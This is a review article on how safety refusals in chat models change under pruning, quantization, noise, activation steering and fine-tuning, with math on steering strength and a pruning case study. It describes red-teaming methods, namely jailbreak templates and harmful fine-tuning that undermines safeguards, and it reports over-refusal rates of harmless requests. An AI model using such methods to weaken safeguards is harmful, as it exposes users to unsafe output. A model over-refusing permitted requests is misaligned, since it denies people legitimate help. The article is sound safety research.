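# Inverted-U Dose-Response Curves in Safety Behavior under Model Perturbation

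## What is changed, what is measured, and what shapes the curve can take

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) deleted 20% of the weights in the attention layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat, and it then refused more disguised harmful requests than before. When they deleted 30%, it refused fewer than the intact model.

A plot of those refusals against the share of weights (the model's learned numbers) removed rises to a peak and then falls, forming an inverted U. Engineers call removing weights pruning, and it is one of several ways people change a language model after its developer has trained it. They also round the weights so that the model fits on a phone, or train it further on their own data. Researchers also inject random noise, or push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Any such change to weights or activations is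 a perturbation, and its strength is the dose.

Developers mostly test safety at dose zero, before any perturbation, but the chat model on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit copy of the model they tested, according to Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Users trust that the copy still refuses the same requests. Some published curves of safety against dose have a peak, but many do not.

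### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model doesn't reliably refuse toxic prompts. The simplest way to teach it to refuse is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on example conversations, including toxic prompts with refusals as the target answers. This doesn't take many examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training set, which was often sufficient to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Preference optimization instead trains on pairs of answers and pushes the model toward the better answer in each pair.

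Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared such methods on the same base models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of direct and disguised harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 34.3%. Adding written-out reasoning about why a request is or isn't safe cut it to 6.7%, and preference optimization to 1.2%. But the training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The base model refused 6.0% of those, the model with plain supervised fine-tuning 59.6%, and the one with preference optimization 34.4%.

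So safety training makes a model more inclined to refuse, rather than giving it a clean detector of harm, and a later perturbation can shift that inclination in either direction. Refusal may also depend on a fairly simple mechanism. Earlier studies that Kaya reviews place refusal mostly in the first few tokens of a reply and trace it to a single direction in the activations, meaning one particular pattern of internal values. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and argues that the single-direction account is too simple. Yet pushing a model along any of the eleven raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, in much the same way.

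### Five perturbations and their doses

Pruning sets weights to zero, and its dose is sparsity, the percentage of weights removed. The method in the opening example, WANDA, scores each weight by its absolute size times the norm of the input that reaches it,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \times \|X_j\|_2,$$

and then deletes the lowest-scoring *s* percent of the weights that feed each output. The percentage always needs an "of what". Twenty percent of the attention weights is a much smaller part of the model than 20% of everything.

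Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. A weight with *b* bits can take 2<sup>*b*</sup> values, so a 4-bit weight can take sixteen. The dose here is bits per weight, and fewer bits means a higher dose, so a plot with bits increasing to the right shows the dose-response curve in mirror image. The labeled bit count is approximate because a quantized model also stores scaling factors. Kaya's 4-bit builds use between 4.25 and 5.00 bits per weight. Quantization can also apply to numbers other than weights. Some systems round the activations along with the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and rounded only the cache, which holds the intermediate values a model keeps for earlier tokens.

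Random noise is the least structured of the five. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen et al., 2024) draws a random direction in the space of all weights, scales it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and adds α times the result to the model. At α = 0.5, the noise is half as large as the weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) adds noise to the activations instead and expresses the dose as a fraction of their standard deviation, for instance 0.08 or 0.10.

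Activation steering adds a fixed direction *v* to the activations *h* at some layer while the model writes its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Researchers compute a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average activation on harmful ones. The dose is the steering strength α, with positive values pushing toward refusal and negative values toward compliance. Joad and colleagues settled on a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. These values are not directly comparable, because the effect of a given strength depends on the size of the model's activations. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the dose in multiples of each model's average activation shift.

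Fine-tuning continues a model's training, and its dose is the number of training steps or examples. Researchers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and test each one. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of dose because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and, above all, on the data. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to undermine the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 Chat. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data for 100 steps, and by one measure the share of successful attacks fell from 10.7% to 6.7%.

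There is no known way to convert between these units, such as from 20% sparsity to a number of bits. The overall size of the weight change doesn't work well as a common scale for refusal either. Kaya constructed random errors exactly as large as the 4-bit rounding error. Their average effect on refusal was close to zero, while the real rounding error moved refusal in opposite directions in two models. A dose is therefore useful for little more than ordering the members of one series, with everything else fixed.

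### Scoring safety

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised as role-play or the like ("jailbreaks"), that get a response scored as harmful or compliant. If every response counts as one or the other, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = 100\% - \text{refusal rate},$$

and an inverted U in refusal is a U in attack success. Hasan and colleagues scored this way, counting everything short of a refusal as a successful attack. On a second set of 5,720 disguised requests, their model refused 5,699 with no pruning, then 5,704, 5,706 and 5,695 at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. The successful attacks number 21, 16, 14 and 25. It is the same result upside down, and a reader who skips the axis label can easily take a safety gain for a loss. (It is also a tiny effect. The whole rise amounts to seven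 replies.) The mirror breaks once the scoring has a third label such as "incoherent", because attack success can then fall with no rise in refusals.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. A high refusal rate is not very informative unless over-refusal is also measured, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Terminology varies between papers, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses "refusal rate" for harmless requests, so lower is better there. Coherence measures whether a response is readable and answers the prompt, whether or not it is safe.

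Xu and colleagues take the requests that the unmodified model refused and report what fraction of them the quantized model answers. This is a sensible way to count damage, but the measure starts at zero and can only go up. If quantization led a model to refuse requests it had previously answered, the measure would not register the gain, so it cannot show an inverted U.

All of these numbers depend on a judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Phrase lists are fast but easily misclassify replies. Peng and colleagues noticed that a base model sometimes repeated its instructions back, and their list counted this as a refusal. Model judges make other mistakes. For one small model that Kaya tested, the automatic judge labeled 21.1% of replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labeling. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the length limit just as the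 model began to comply.

The choice of judge sometimes changes the shape of the curve, which matters more than an error in its level. Liu and colleagues ran four increasing doses of activation noise and scored the outputs with three judges. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier, measured attack success rose steeply throughout, from 12.0% to 19.3%, 37.3% and 62.7%. With a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, it rose from 14.2% to 20.3% and 25.7%, then fell to 23.3% at the highest dose.

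### Four shapes

The table shows invented refusal rates, in percent, for four models at five doses.

| Shape | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise then fall | 70 | 78 | 84 | 72 | 40 |
| Flat then sudden drop | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Steady decline | 70 | 61 | 52 | 43 | 34 |
| Rise then saturation | 70 | 84 | 93 | 97 | 98 |

Only the top row is an inverted U. Its peak, the dose with the highest refusal rate, is at 2. Its threshold is the dose beyond which safety falls below a stated level. If that level is the unmodified model's, the threshold lies between 3 and 4. The flat curve also has its threshold between 3 and 4, but it has no meaningful peak.

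Published experiments show the other three shapes. Peng and colleagues saw the flat curve with its sudden drop when they added random noise to four chat models, and named the flat part a "safety basin". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the same idea and warns that a single large training update can leave the basin where many small ones might stay inside. Xu and colleagues found an even more abrupt drop in Gemma-2, which lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one. Liu and colleagues' experiments mostly show a steady decline in safety. As weight noise increased through three levels, Llama Guard's attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 11.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%.

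Steering a model toward refusal makes its refusal rate rise and then saturate. Joad and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. With a direction derived from general safety refusals, the refusal rate on harmful prompts was 95% at strength 10, 97% at 30 and 100% at 60, while the rate on harmless prompts (over-refusal) was 25%, 59% and 99%. The share of all 200 prompts handled correctly, computed from the same outputs, follows an inverted U: 50% unsteered, then 85%, 69% and 50.5%. Whether the model has a peak therefore depends on whether one plots refusals or correct decisions.

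The choice of prompts can also change the curve's shape. LLaMA-2 Chat answered only 0.19% of the plain harmful requests from Peng and colleagues, so its refusal rate could barely rise, and a curve can look flat simply because it starts near the maximum. When they switched to jailbreak prompts that worked on the unmodified model, small amounts of noise made the attacks fail more often.

### How many doses it takes

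Toxicologists encountered this problem first. In the 1880s, the German physician Hugo Schulz found that disinfectant doses too small to harm yeast made it give off more carbon dioxide than untreated yeast. He suspected an experimental error until the result kept recurring, as Calabrese (2016) recounts in *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*. The name for such a low-dose benefit, hormesis, came in 1943 from work on red cedar extracts and fungi. Critics still object to the implication that a response of this shape is good for the organism, for example in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*. The shape carries over to language models, but the biology doesn't, because biologists often explain hormesis as an organism overcompensating for damage, and a pruned network repairs nothing. The need to test several low doses also carries over. In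 the bacterial studies that Calabrese describes, the low-dose rise showed up consistently when the experimenters included several doses below the toxic threshold.

The invented table shows why. At doses 0 and 4 alone, three of the four curves fall. At 0 and 2 alone, the peaked curve and the saturating one both rise. Doses 0, 2 and 4 happen to separate all four, but 0, 3 and 4 would not do so reliably. The peaked curve would then read 70, 72, 40 and the flat one 70, 70, 15, and that two-point difference is weak evidence of a peak.

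An inverted U therefore needs at least a zero dose and one dose on each side of the peak, with the reading on the rising side clearly above the zero-dose level. Even this only brackets the peak. Readings of 70, 78 and 72 at doses 0, 1 and 3 are compatible with a maximum almost anywhere between 0 and 3. Showing that a drop is sudden requires closely spaced doses around it. Whole-number bit widths are too coarse for this, because going from 3 bits to 2 halves the number of available values. Saturation is always provisional, because the curve could change beyond the last dose tested. *Which Words a Model Fears* found that refusal rose with steering dose in all eight models it tested, up to a dose of 1.5, but refusal could level off or fall at higher doses.

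## Mathematical models that predict a peak

Of the five perturbations, steering has the most developed theory, because raising its dose only scales up one fixed vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified language model, the probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls as steering strength grows, but the total probability of the steered concept never falls. Refusal is more like a concept than a token, so the two results together support an inverted U in refusal less strongly than the token result alone would.

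### How steering reweights the next token

The simplified model stores one vector $h_j$ for each context $c_j$, meaning the text so far. It multiplies that vector by a matrix $W$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. The model has no attention or stack of layers. Training can set the vectors to any values, on the assumption that a large network is flexible enough to fit any data.

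The training data are just as simple. Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. The paper's toy vocabulary has three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek letters. A context contains tokens from a single concept, such as "aab", but the next token may come from another concept. Each token has one probability of following any context from its own concept and a lower probability of following any other context. The theory also assumes that the trained model reproduces these probabilities perfectly.

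The steering vector is a difference of means, like the refusal direction described earlier, here taken between *q* contexts that show the target concept (the set *P*) and *q* that don't (the set *N*):

$$v = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} h_i - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} h_i.$$

Everything before the softmax is linear, so adding α*v* to a context's vector adds α times the matching difference in average logits. In a perfectly trained model, the logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that the softmax cancels. Steering therefore raises the logit of token *z* by α*M*(*z*), where

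$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i).$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call *M*(*z*) the token's log-odds. It measures how much more typical the token is of the target contexts than of the comparison contexts. If *M* = 2, the token is about 7.4 times as likely after the target contexts, since e² ≈ 7.4. The softmax exponentiates the raised logit, which gives

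$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

So steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(α*M*) and then divides by the new total. A token with positive *M* gets an ever larger multiplier, but the total grows too, and the token's share shrinks once the total grows faster than its own multiplier. Taking the derivative of the logarithm shows where that happens:

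$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha), \qquad \bar{M}(\alpha) = \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z').$$

A token's probability increases with α while its log-odds *M* exceed the average log-odds of the steered model. Unless all tokens have the same log-odds, that average also increases with α, because its derivative is the variance of *M*. The average approaches the lowest *M* in the vocabulary at very negative strengths and the highest at very positive ones. It therefore equals each intermediate *M* at exactly one strength, where the probability of any token with that *M* peaks. The average never reaches either extreme, so tokens with the highest *M* keep gaining probability as α increases, and tokens with the lowest keep losing it.

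The model also implies that tokens with lower log-odds peak earlier. In this model all target tokens have positive *M* and all others have zero or negative *M*, so off-target tokens are already declining while target tokens still rise. Some peaks lie at negative strengths, so a sweep over positive strengths would show only a decline for those tokens. A token rises from strength 0 only if its log-odds exceed the unsteered average.

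### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has three possible tokens after a harmful request: one that begins an answer (comply), one that begins a refusal (refuse), and one that leads to useless text (degenerate). Their unsteered probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their log-odds are 0, 2 and 3. The formula above gives the following probabilities.

| Strength α | Comply | Refuse | Degenerate | Average *M* | Refuse + degenerate |
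|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.377 | 0.114 | 1.09 | 0.490 |
| 1.73 | 0.162 | 0.515 | 0.323 | 2.00 | 0.838 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.499 | 0.410 | 2.23 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.307 | 0.685 | 2.67 | 0.992 |

Refusal peaks where the average *M* equals refusal's own value of 2. Multiplying both sides of that condition by the total gives

$$2(0.09e^{2\alpha}) + 3(0.01e^{3\alpha}) = 2\left(0.90 + 0.09e^{2\alpha} + 0.01e^{3\alpha}\right).$$

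The refusal terms cancel and leave

$$0.01e^{3\alpha} = 1.80, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 180 \approx 1.73.$$

Up to that strength, refusal becomes more likely, mostly because probability shifts to it from compliance. Beyond that strength, compliance has little probability left, so refusal loses more to the degenerate token than it gains from compliance and becomes less likely.

Because of this cancellation, the peak's position depends on the ratio of compliance's starting probability to degeneration's. Refusal's starting probability matters only because it limits how much probability is left for the other two. If the degenerate token starts at 0.001 and compliance at 0.909, the peak moves out to a strength of about 2.50 and rises to about 0.83. The ratio, and therefore the peak, differs from prompt to prompt, which is a reason to choose the strength separately for each prompt.

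(The zero for compliance is only a convention. Adding the same number to all three log-odds changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels in the division.)

### The whole concept keeps rising

The degenerate token has positive log-odds relative to compliance, so in the theory it belongs to the target concept along with refusal. It could be a word such as "sorry", which rarely opens a response but is very typical of refusals, and which a heavily steered model repeats endlessly. The last column of the table sums the values for the refusal and degenerate tokens, and this sum never falls.

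Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this in general. Let *F* be the total probability of all target tokens. Then

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = F(1-F)\left(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}\right),$$

where the two μ's are the average log-odds inside and outside the target concept. All target tokens have positive log-odds and no other token does, so the bracket is always positive and *F* always rises. If the bracket were constant, the solution would be an ordinary logistic curve. It varies somewhat with α, so the actual curve is a sigmoid with a stretched horizontal axis.

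Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived a sigmoid in a different way. They treat steering as changing the prior odds that the model assigns to a concept, with each unit of steering strength adding a constant to the log of those odds. They fitted this relation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of questions about personas such as psychopathy, varying both the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on strengths held out of the fit. However, they restricted the main analysis to strengths where behavior changes in only one direction. They note that the relation fails at larger strengths, so the correlation is not evidence about behavior there.

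Measured refusal does fall at larger steering strengths in some models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that refusal in two Qwen3 models peaked and then collapsed to near zero. The three-token example can reproduce a fall, but only because its refusal curve leaves out a token that the steering vector promotes even more strongly. If every target token counted as a refusal, the theory would rule out a fall, so something else would have to cause it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest two possible causes.

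One is normalization, which the simplified model lacks. A real transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before each block of computation and again before the final logits. The common version, RMSNorm, is

$$\text{LN}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} \odot \gamma,$$

where *d* is the number of entries in the vector and γ is a learned weight for each entry. After steering at one layer, the final activation is *h* + α*v* + *R*(α), where *R* collects whatever the later layers add. Those layers normalize their own inputs, so *R* stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually α*v* swamps the other two terms, and the logits approach

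$$\text{LN}(v)\,W^\top.$$

The formula no longer contains the prompt, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. Whether it still refuses depends on which tokens the normalized vector makes most likely. If the model produces only dashes, for example, its refusal rate is zero under any judge that requires an actual refusal.

Steering works mainly through direction, which normalization preserves. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as toxicity and sentiment in the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Turning an activation toward *v* can therefore strengthen the concept only until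 the two point the same way, while everything else the activation encoded about the prompt shrinks in proportion.

The other candidate is a takeover by degenerate tokens, often punctuation. The three-token example shows how such a takeover works arithmetically, but real punctuation doesn't fit the theory well. A period is hardly typical of any one concept, so its log-odds should be near zero, and the simplified model doesn't explain why it would dominate the output. The evidence for this candidate comes from experiments.

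### Eleven models and twelve concepts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying, sycophancy and mathematics, but not refusal.

To build each vector, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 passages that express the concept. The comparison set was either 500 passages expressing its opposite or 500 that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt. They then took the eight most likely tokens at strength 200 and measured their probabilities at lower strengths. As strength increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. With a vector for joy, the most likely tokens included "happiness",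 "ecstatic" and "laughter". The pattern held under several changes of method, such as using only ten passages per set, though steering an early layer often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept.

The theory also predicts that the tokens with the greatest log-odds will dominate at large steering strengths, but this prediction held up less well. In the experiments, it was true when the researchers steered the final layer but not, in general, when they steered intermediate layers, where most practical steering happens. The predicted rise and fall of single tokens still looks robust, but log-odds are a poor guide to which token dominates.

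For whole concepts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, as predicted, but the appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. In some failures, a dash or a period was the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

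Other failures came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured level of evil rose at low steering strength, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from outputs with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly labeled evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of this rise. A small peak at low strength can therefore be entirely due to labeling errors.

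Their scoring also makes a sigmoid more likely. The standard judge prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a model that endlessly repeats "murderous" receives the top score for evil. The same outputs could produce an inverted U if the judge required a readable answer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored coherence separately and found that trait scores peaked at moderate strengths while coherence fell steadily.

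### The cost of steering starts out quadratic

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. For small strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that steering raises it by

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \,\text{Var}_j(M)\,\alpha^2 + o(\alpha^2),$$

where π<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of the data with context *j*, Var<sub>*j*</sub>(*M*) is the variance of the log-odds among the unsteered model's next tokens, and the last term becomes negligible as α shrinks. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already fits its data perfectly. It sits at the bottom of a valley, where a small step in any direction costs almost nothing.

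The main theoretical reason to expect a useful range of doses is that refusal starts rising immediately, while damage starts at a rate of zero. In the three-token example, refusal initially rises at a rate of 0.09 × (2 − 0.21) ≈ 0.16 per unit of strength. If all contexts were like the one in the example, the variance would be about 0.41 and the formula would give damage of 0.20α². At α = 0.1 this is 0.0020, close to the exact 0.0022. At α = 1 it is 0.20, but the exact value is 0.36, so the approximation is already poor well before the peak.

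At still larger strengths, cross-entropy ends up growing nearly linearly in the simplified model but levels off in a real transformer. It levels off because normalization makes the output independent of the prompt, so increasing the strength can't degrade it further. The researchers measured both the initial quadratic growth and the plateau on a million tokens of web text. They suggest discarding strengths at which the output has clearly degenerated, then choosing the one that produces the most of the target concept while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit.

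Steering strength alone doesn't determine the damage, however. Aparin and Gaintseva held the direction of the steered activation constant and changed only its length. Under strong steering, lengthening it modestly cut perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little effect on the concept. Two steering methods can therefore produce the same gain but quite different damage. A sweep over α changes direction and length together, so its peak is specific to that combination.

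Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a similar asymmetry from different assumptions. They score aligned answers +1 and misaligned ones −1, and write *B*<sub>0</sub> for the unsteered average. If the steering vectors add up to a change in the final layer that separates aligned from misaligned answers, then the average score at strength *r* is at least

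$$\tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \text{arctanh}\,B_0),$$

where Δ measures how cleanly the change separates the answers and λ converts strength into a change in the final layer. With Δλ = 1 and *B*<sub>0</sub> = −0.5, this bound is 0.42 at *r* = 1 and 0.90 at *r* = 2, and it approaches 1. Their other theorem concerns helpfulness, defined as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. They assume that steering acts as random noise on such questions, and obtain an upper bound that falls with *r*² near zero and decays toward zero for large *r*.

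Tests on Llama 2 13B and its chat version matched both shapes. A strength of 2.5 turned the average behavior score from negative to positive, with only a moderate loss on multiple-choice questions. Neither curve is an inverted U in safety. For harmful requests, the score depends on whether the model carries out the instruction, so a garbled reply presumably counts as aligned. A peak appears only when one combines the two curves, for instance by counting only answers that are both safe and useful.

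### A saturating benefit and an accelerating damage

The same idea works without any assumption about tokens. Suppose a perturbation of dose *x* brings a benefit that levels off and a damage that grows faster and faster. A simple formula for measured safety is

$$S(x) = S_0 + B\left(1 - e^{-x/k}\right) - ax - cx^2.$$

Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is the safety of the unmodified model, *B* is the largest possible benefit, and *k* sets how quickly the benefit arrives. The constants *a* and *c* set the damage. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak condition

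$$\frac{B}{k}\,e^{-x/k} = a + 2cx.$$

The left side is the benefit of a small increase in dose, and the right side is the damage. If *c* is positive, the left side falls and the right side rises as the dose increases, so they cross at most once, and they cross at a positive dose only if *B*/*k* is greater than *a*. With a starting refusal rate of 70%, *B* = 20 percentage points, *k* = 1, *a* = 0 and *c* = 2, refusal peaks at 81% at a dose of about 1.33 and drops below its starting level beyond a dose of about 3.09. If *a* were 20 or more, refusal would fall from the start.

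With no damage, the formula gives a rise followed by saturation, and with no benefit it gives a decline. Replacing the square with a much higher power gives a curve that stays flat and then drops. Since one family of formulas covers all four shapes, a good fit to a peaked curve is weak evidence about the mechanism. To show that there are two effects, researchers have to measure them separately, for instance by tracking coherence alongside refusal.

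Toxicologists fit low-dose benefits with formulas of a related kind. *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships* compares two of them, and its Brain–Cousens model can be written with *U* as the response at dose zero and *L* as the level at very high doses:

$$y = L + \frac{U - L + fx}{1 + (x/e)^b}.$$

The term *fx* represents stimulation, and the denominator represents an ordinary toxic decline whose steepness depends on *b*. Here *e* is a dose scale, not the base of natural logarithms. The equation multiplies the benefit by a damage factor instead of subtracting damage from it. This may suit language models better, since a model too damaged to write a sentence also can't write a refusal.

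Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fitted a multiplicative formula to language models. They compared three interventions in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B: steering vectors, direct changes to the weights of one layer, and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. After training each change once, they scaled it up and down by a multiplier *m*. They measured the model's preference for answers that express a concept over answers that express its opposite, as log-odds, and fitted

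$$\text{preference}(m) = (sm + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

The first factor is the intended push. The factor *D* stands for how well the rest of the network can still process the altered activation, and it shrinks as the activation moves away from the region that training made familiar. In the simplest case, with β and *m*<sub>0</sub> equal to zero, the curve for positive *m* peaks at

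$$m = \sqrt{\frac{L}{2p - 1}}$$

if *p* is greater than ½. At exactly ½ it levels off, and below ½ it never stops rising. The same formula thus allows a peak or a plateau, and the measured preference curves typically flattened at large multipliers. Task competence behaved differently. It was highest near *m* = 0 and declined on both sides.

The fits were close, with R² mostly above 0.95 and a low of 0.83. But the preference formula has six adjustable parameters for positive multipliers alone, so it is not hard to fit to a smooth curve. Xu, Wu and colleagues also caution that their experiments mostly concern attributes such as sentiment and style, leaving safety-critical content largely unexplored.

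### How far the models reach

Steering fits the assumptions best, but even with steering, refusal doesn't fully fit them. Refusal isn't a separate set of words, since "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" share nearly every token. A real prompt also mixes several concepts. Finally, the theorems of Taimeskhanov and colleagues cover a single next token, whereas a judge labels a whole reply, in which an early mistake affects everything after it.

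Scaling one finished fine-tuning update, as Xu, Wu and colleagues did, is mathematically close to steering, but a series of checkpoints differs because each training step changes direction. Wolf and colleagues note that a single step of preference training resembles a small steering step. They leave the full analysis to future work because training does not necessarily add random noise to a model's other abilities, as a large steering vector does. Researchers have also fitted a law that combines a gain with a growing penalty to reward over-optimization, where training against an imperfect score first helps and then hurts.

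None of these studies tested random noise, quantization or pruning. The two-effects formula makes sense at least for noise along one fixed random direction, because the dose scales a single change. To a first approximation, a random direction is as likely to lower refusal as to raise it. Some directions should show a small peak by chance, but averaging over many directions should cancel the first-order effect on refusal. This is consistent with the near-zero average effect of Kaya's random errors.

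Removing a bit in quantization roughly doubles the spacing between the values a weight can take, which makes accelerating damage plausible. It also produces a new pattern of rounding errors, so quantization doesn't scale a fixed change. The benefit term could be positive or negative, as Kaya's two models suggest.

Pruning fits the theory even less well. Going from 10% to 20% sparsity removes more weights, but the WANDA score does not distinguish weights that support refusal from weights that support compliance. The formula can describe a peak like the one Hasan and colleagues found at 20%, but no one could have used it to predict the peak's position, or even its existence, without first measuring the benefit and the damage.

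## Dose sweeps of pruning

The LLaMA-2 Chat sweep by Hasan and colleagues is still the main evidence that pruning can produce a safety peak. In most later tests on other models, light pruning barely affected safety and heavy pruning harmed it.

### How WANDA chooses weights

Magnitude pruning, the older standard method, deletes the smallest weights. This works badly in large language models because a weight affects the output through its product with its input, and a few inputs in these models are about 100 times larger than the rest. To address this, *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced WANDA, which scores weights by those products and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100, magnitude pruning deletes the second weight, which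 contributes 10 to the output, while WANDA deletes the first, which contributes 0.5.

Sun and colleagues estimated the size of each input by running 128 passages of web text through the model. WANDA ranks the weights separately for each output, which worked better in language models than ranking a whole layer together. It needs no retraining and doesn't change the remaining weights, so any change in refusals must come from the deletions. SparseGPT, the main alternative, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-2 7B averaged 56.2% on seven tasks with WANDA and 51.1% with magnitude pruning, compared with 59.7% unpruned.

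### The 2024 sweep

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories, including misinformation, cybercrime and hate speech. They put every task into ten jailbreak templates: four role-plays, three that shift attention to another activity and three that claim special privileges. They ran the resulting 2,250 prompts on three 7-billion-parameter chat models, each tested unpruned and with 10%, 20% and 30% of its attention weights removed. They labeled the replies with a GPT-3.5 Turbo model fine-tuned on 150 hand-labeled examples. Its labels matched the human labels on all 59 held-out examples.

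LLaMA-2 Chat was initially the safest of the three models and improved the most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across the five categories, then fell below the unpruned level at 30% pruning. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately. Mistral Instruct v0.2, which refused nothing in some categories, hardly changed.

Incomplete answers, meaning attempts that were irrelevant, inadequate or wrong, count as successful attacks here. This makes the rise more convincing, because nonsense was not counted as a refusal. But it makes the fall at 30% harder to interpret, because a failed attempt to help counts against the model as much as working instructions do.

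Pruning LLaMA-2 Chat to 20% sparsity, where refusals peaked, reduced its capability only slightly. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 48.3% to 47.5% at 20% sparsity and 47.0% at 30%. Its score on grade-school math fell from 19.7% to 18.2% and then 15.5%. On questions about documents of about 2,000 tokens, which are longer than any of the jailbreak prompts, it scored 52.2% unpruned, 52.0% at 20% and 48.7% at 30%. The model is therefore unlikely to have refused more at 20% because it no longer understood the requests.

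### Does pruning act as regularization?

Regularization is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on unfamiliar data. Hasan and colleagues propose that pruning does this for safety training, so that a lightly pruned copy of LLaMA-2 Chat, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, refuses odd-looking jailbreaks more reliably than the original.

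Their main evidence concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Pruning sharpened attention, concentrating it on fewer tokens. They then measured what share of the attention from the harmful task's tokens went to other task tokens rather than to the surrounding template. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusal.

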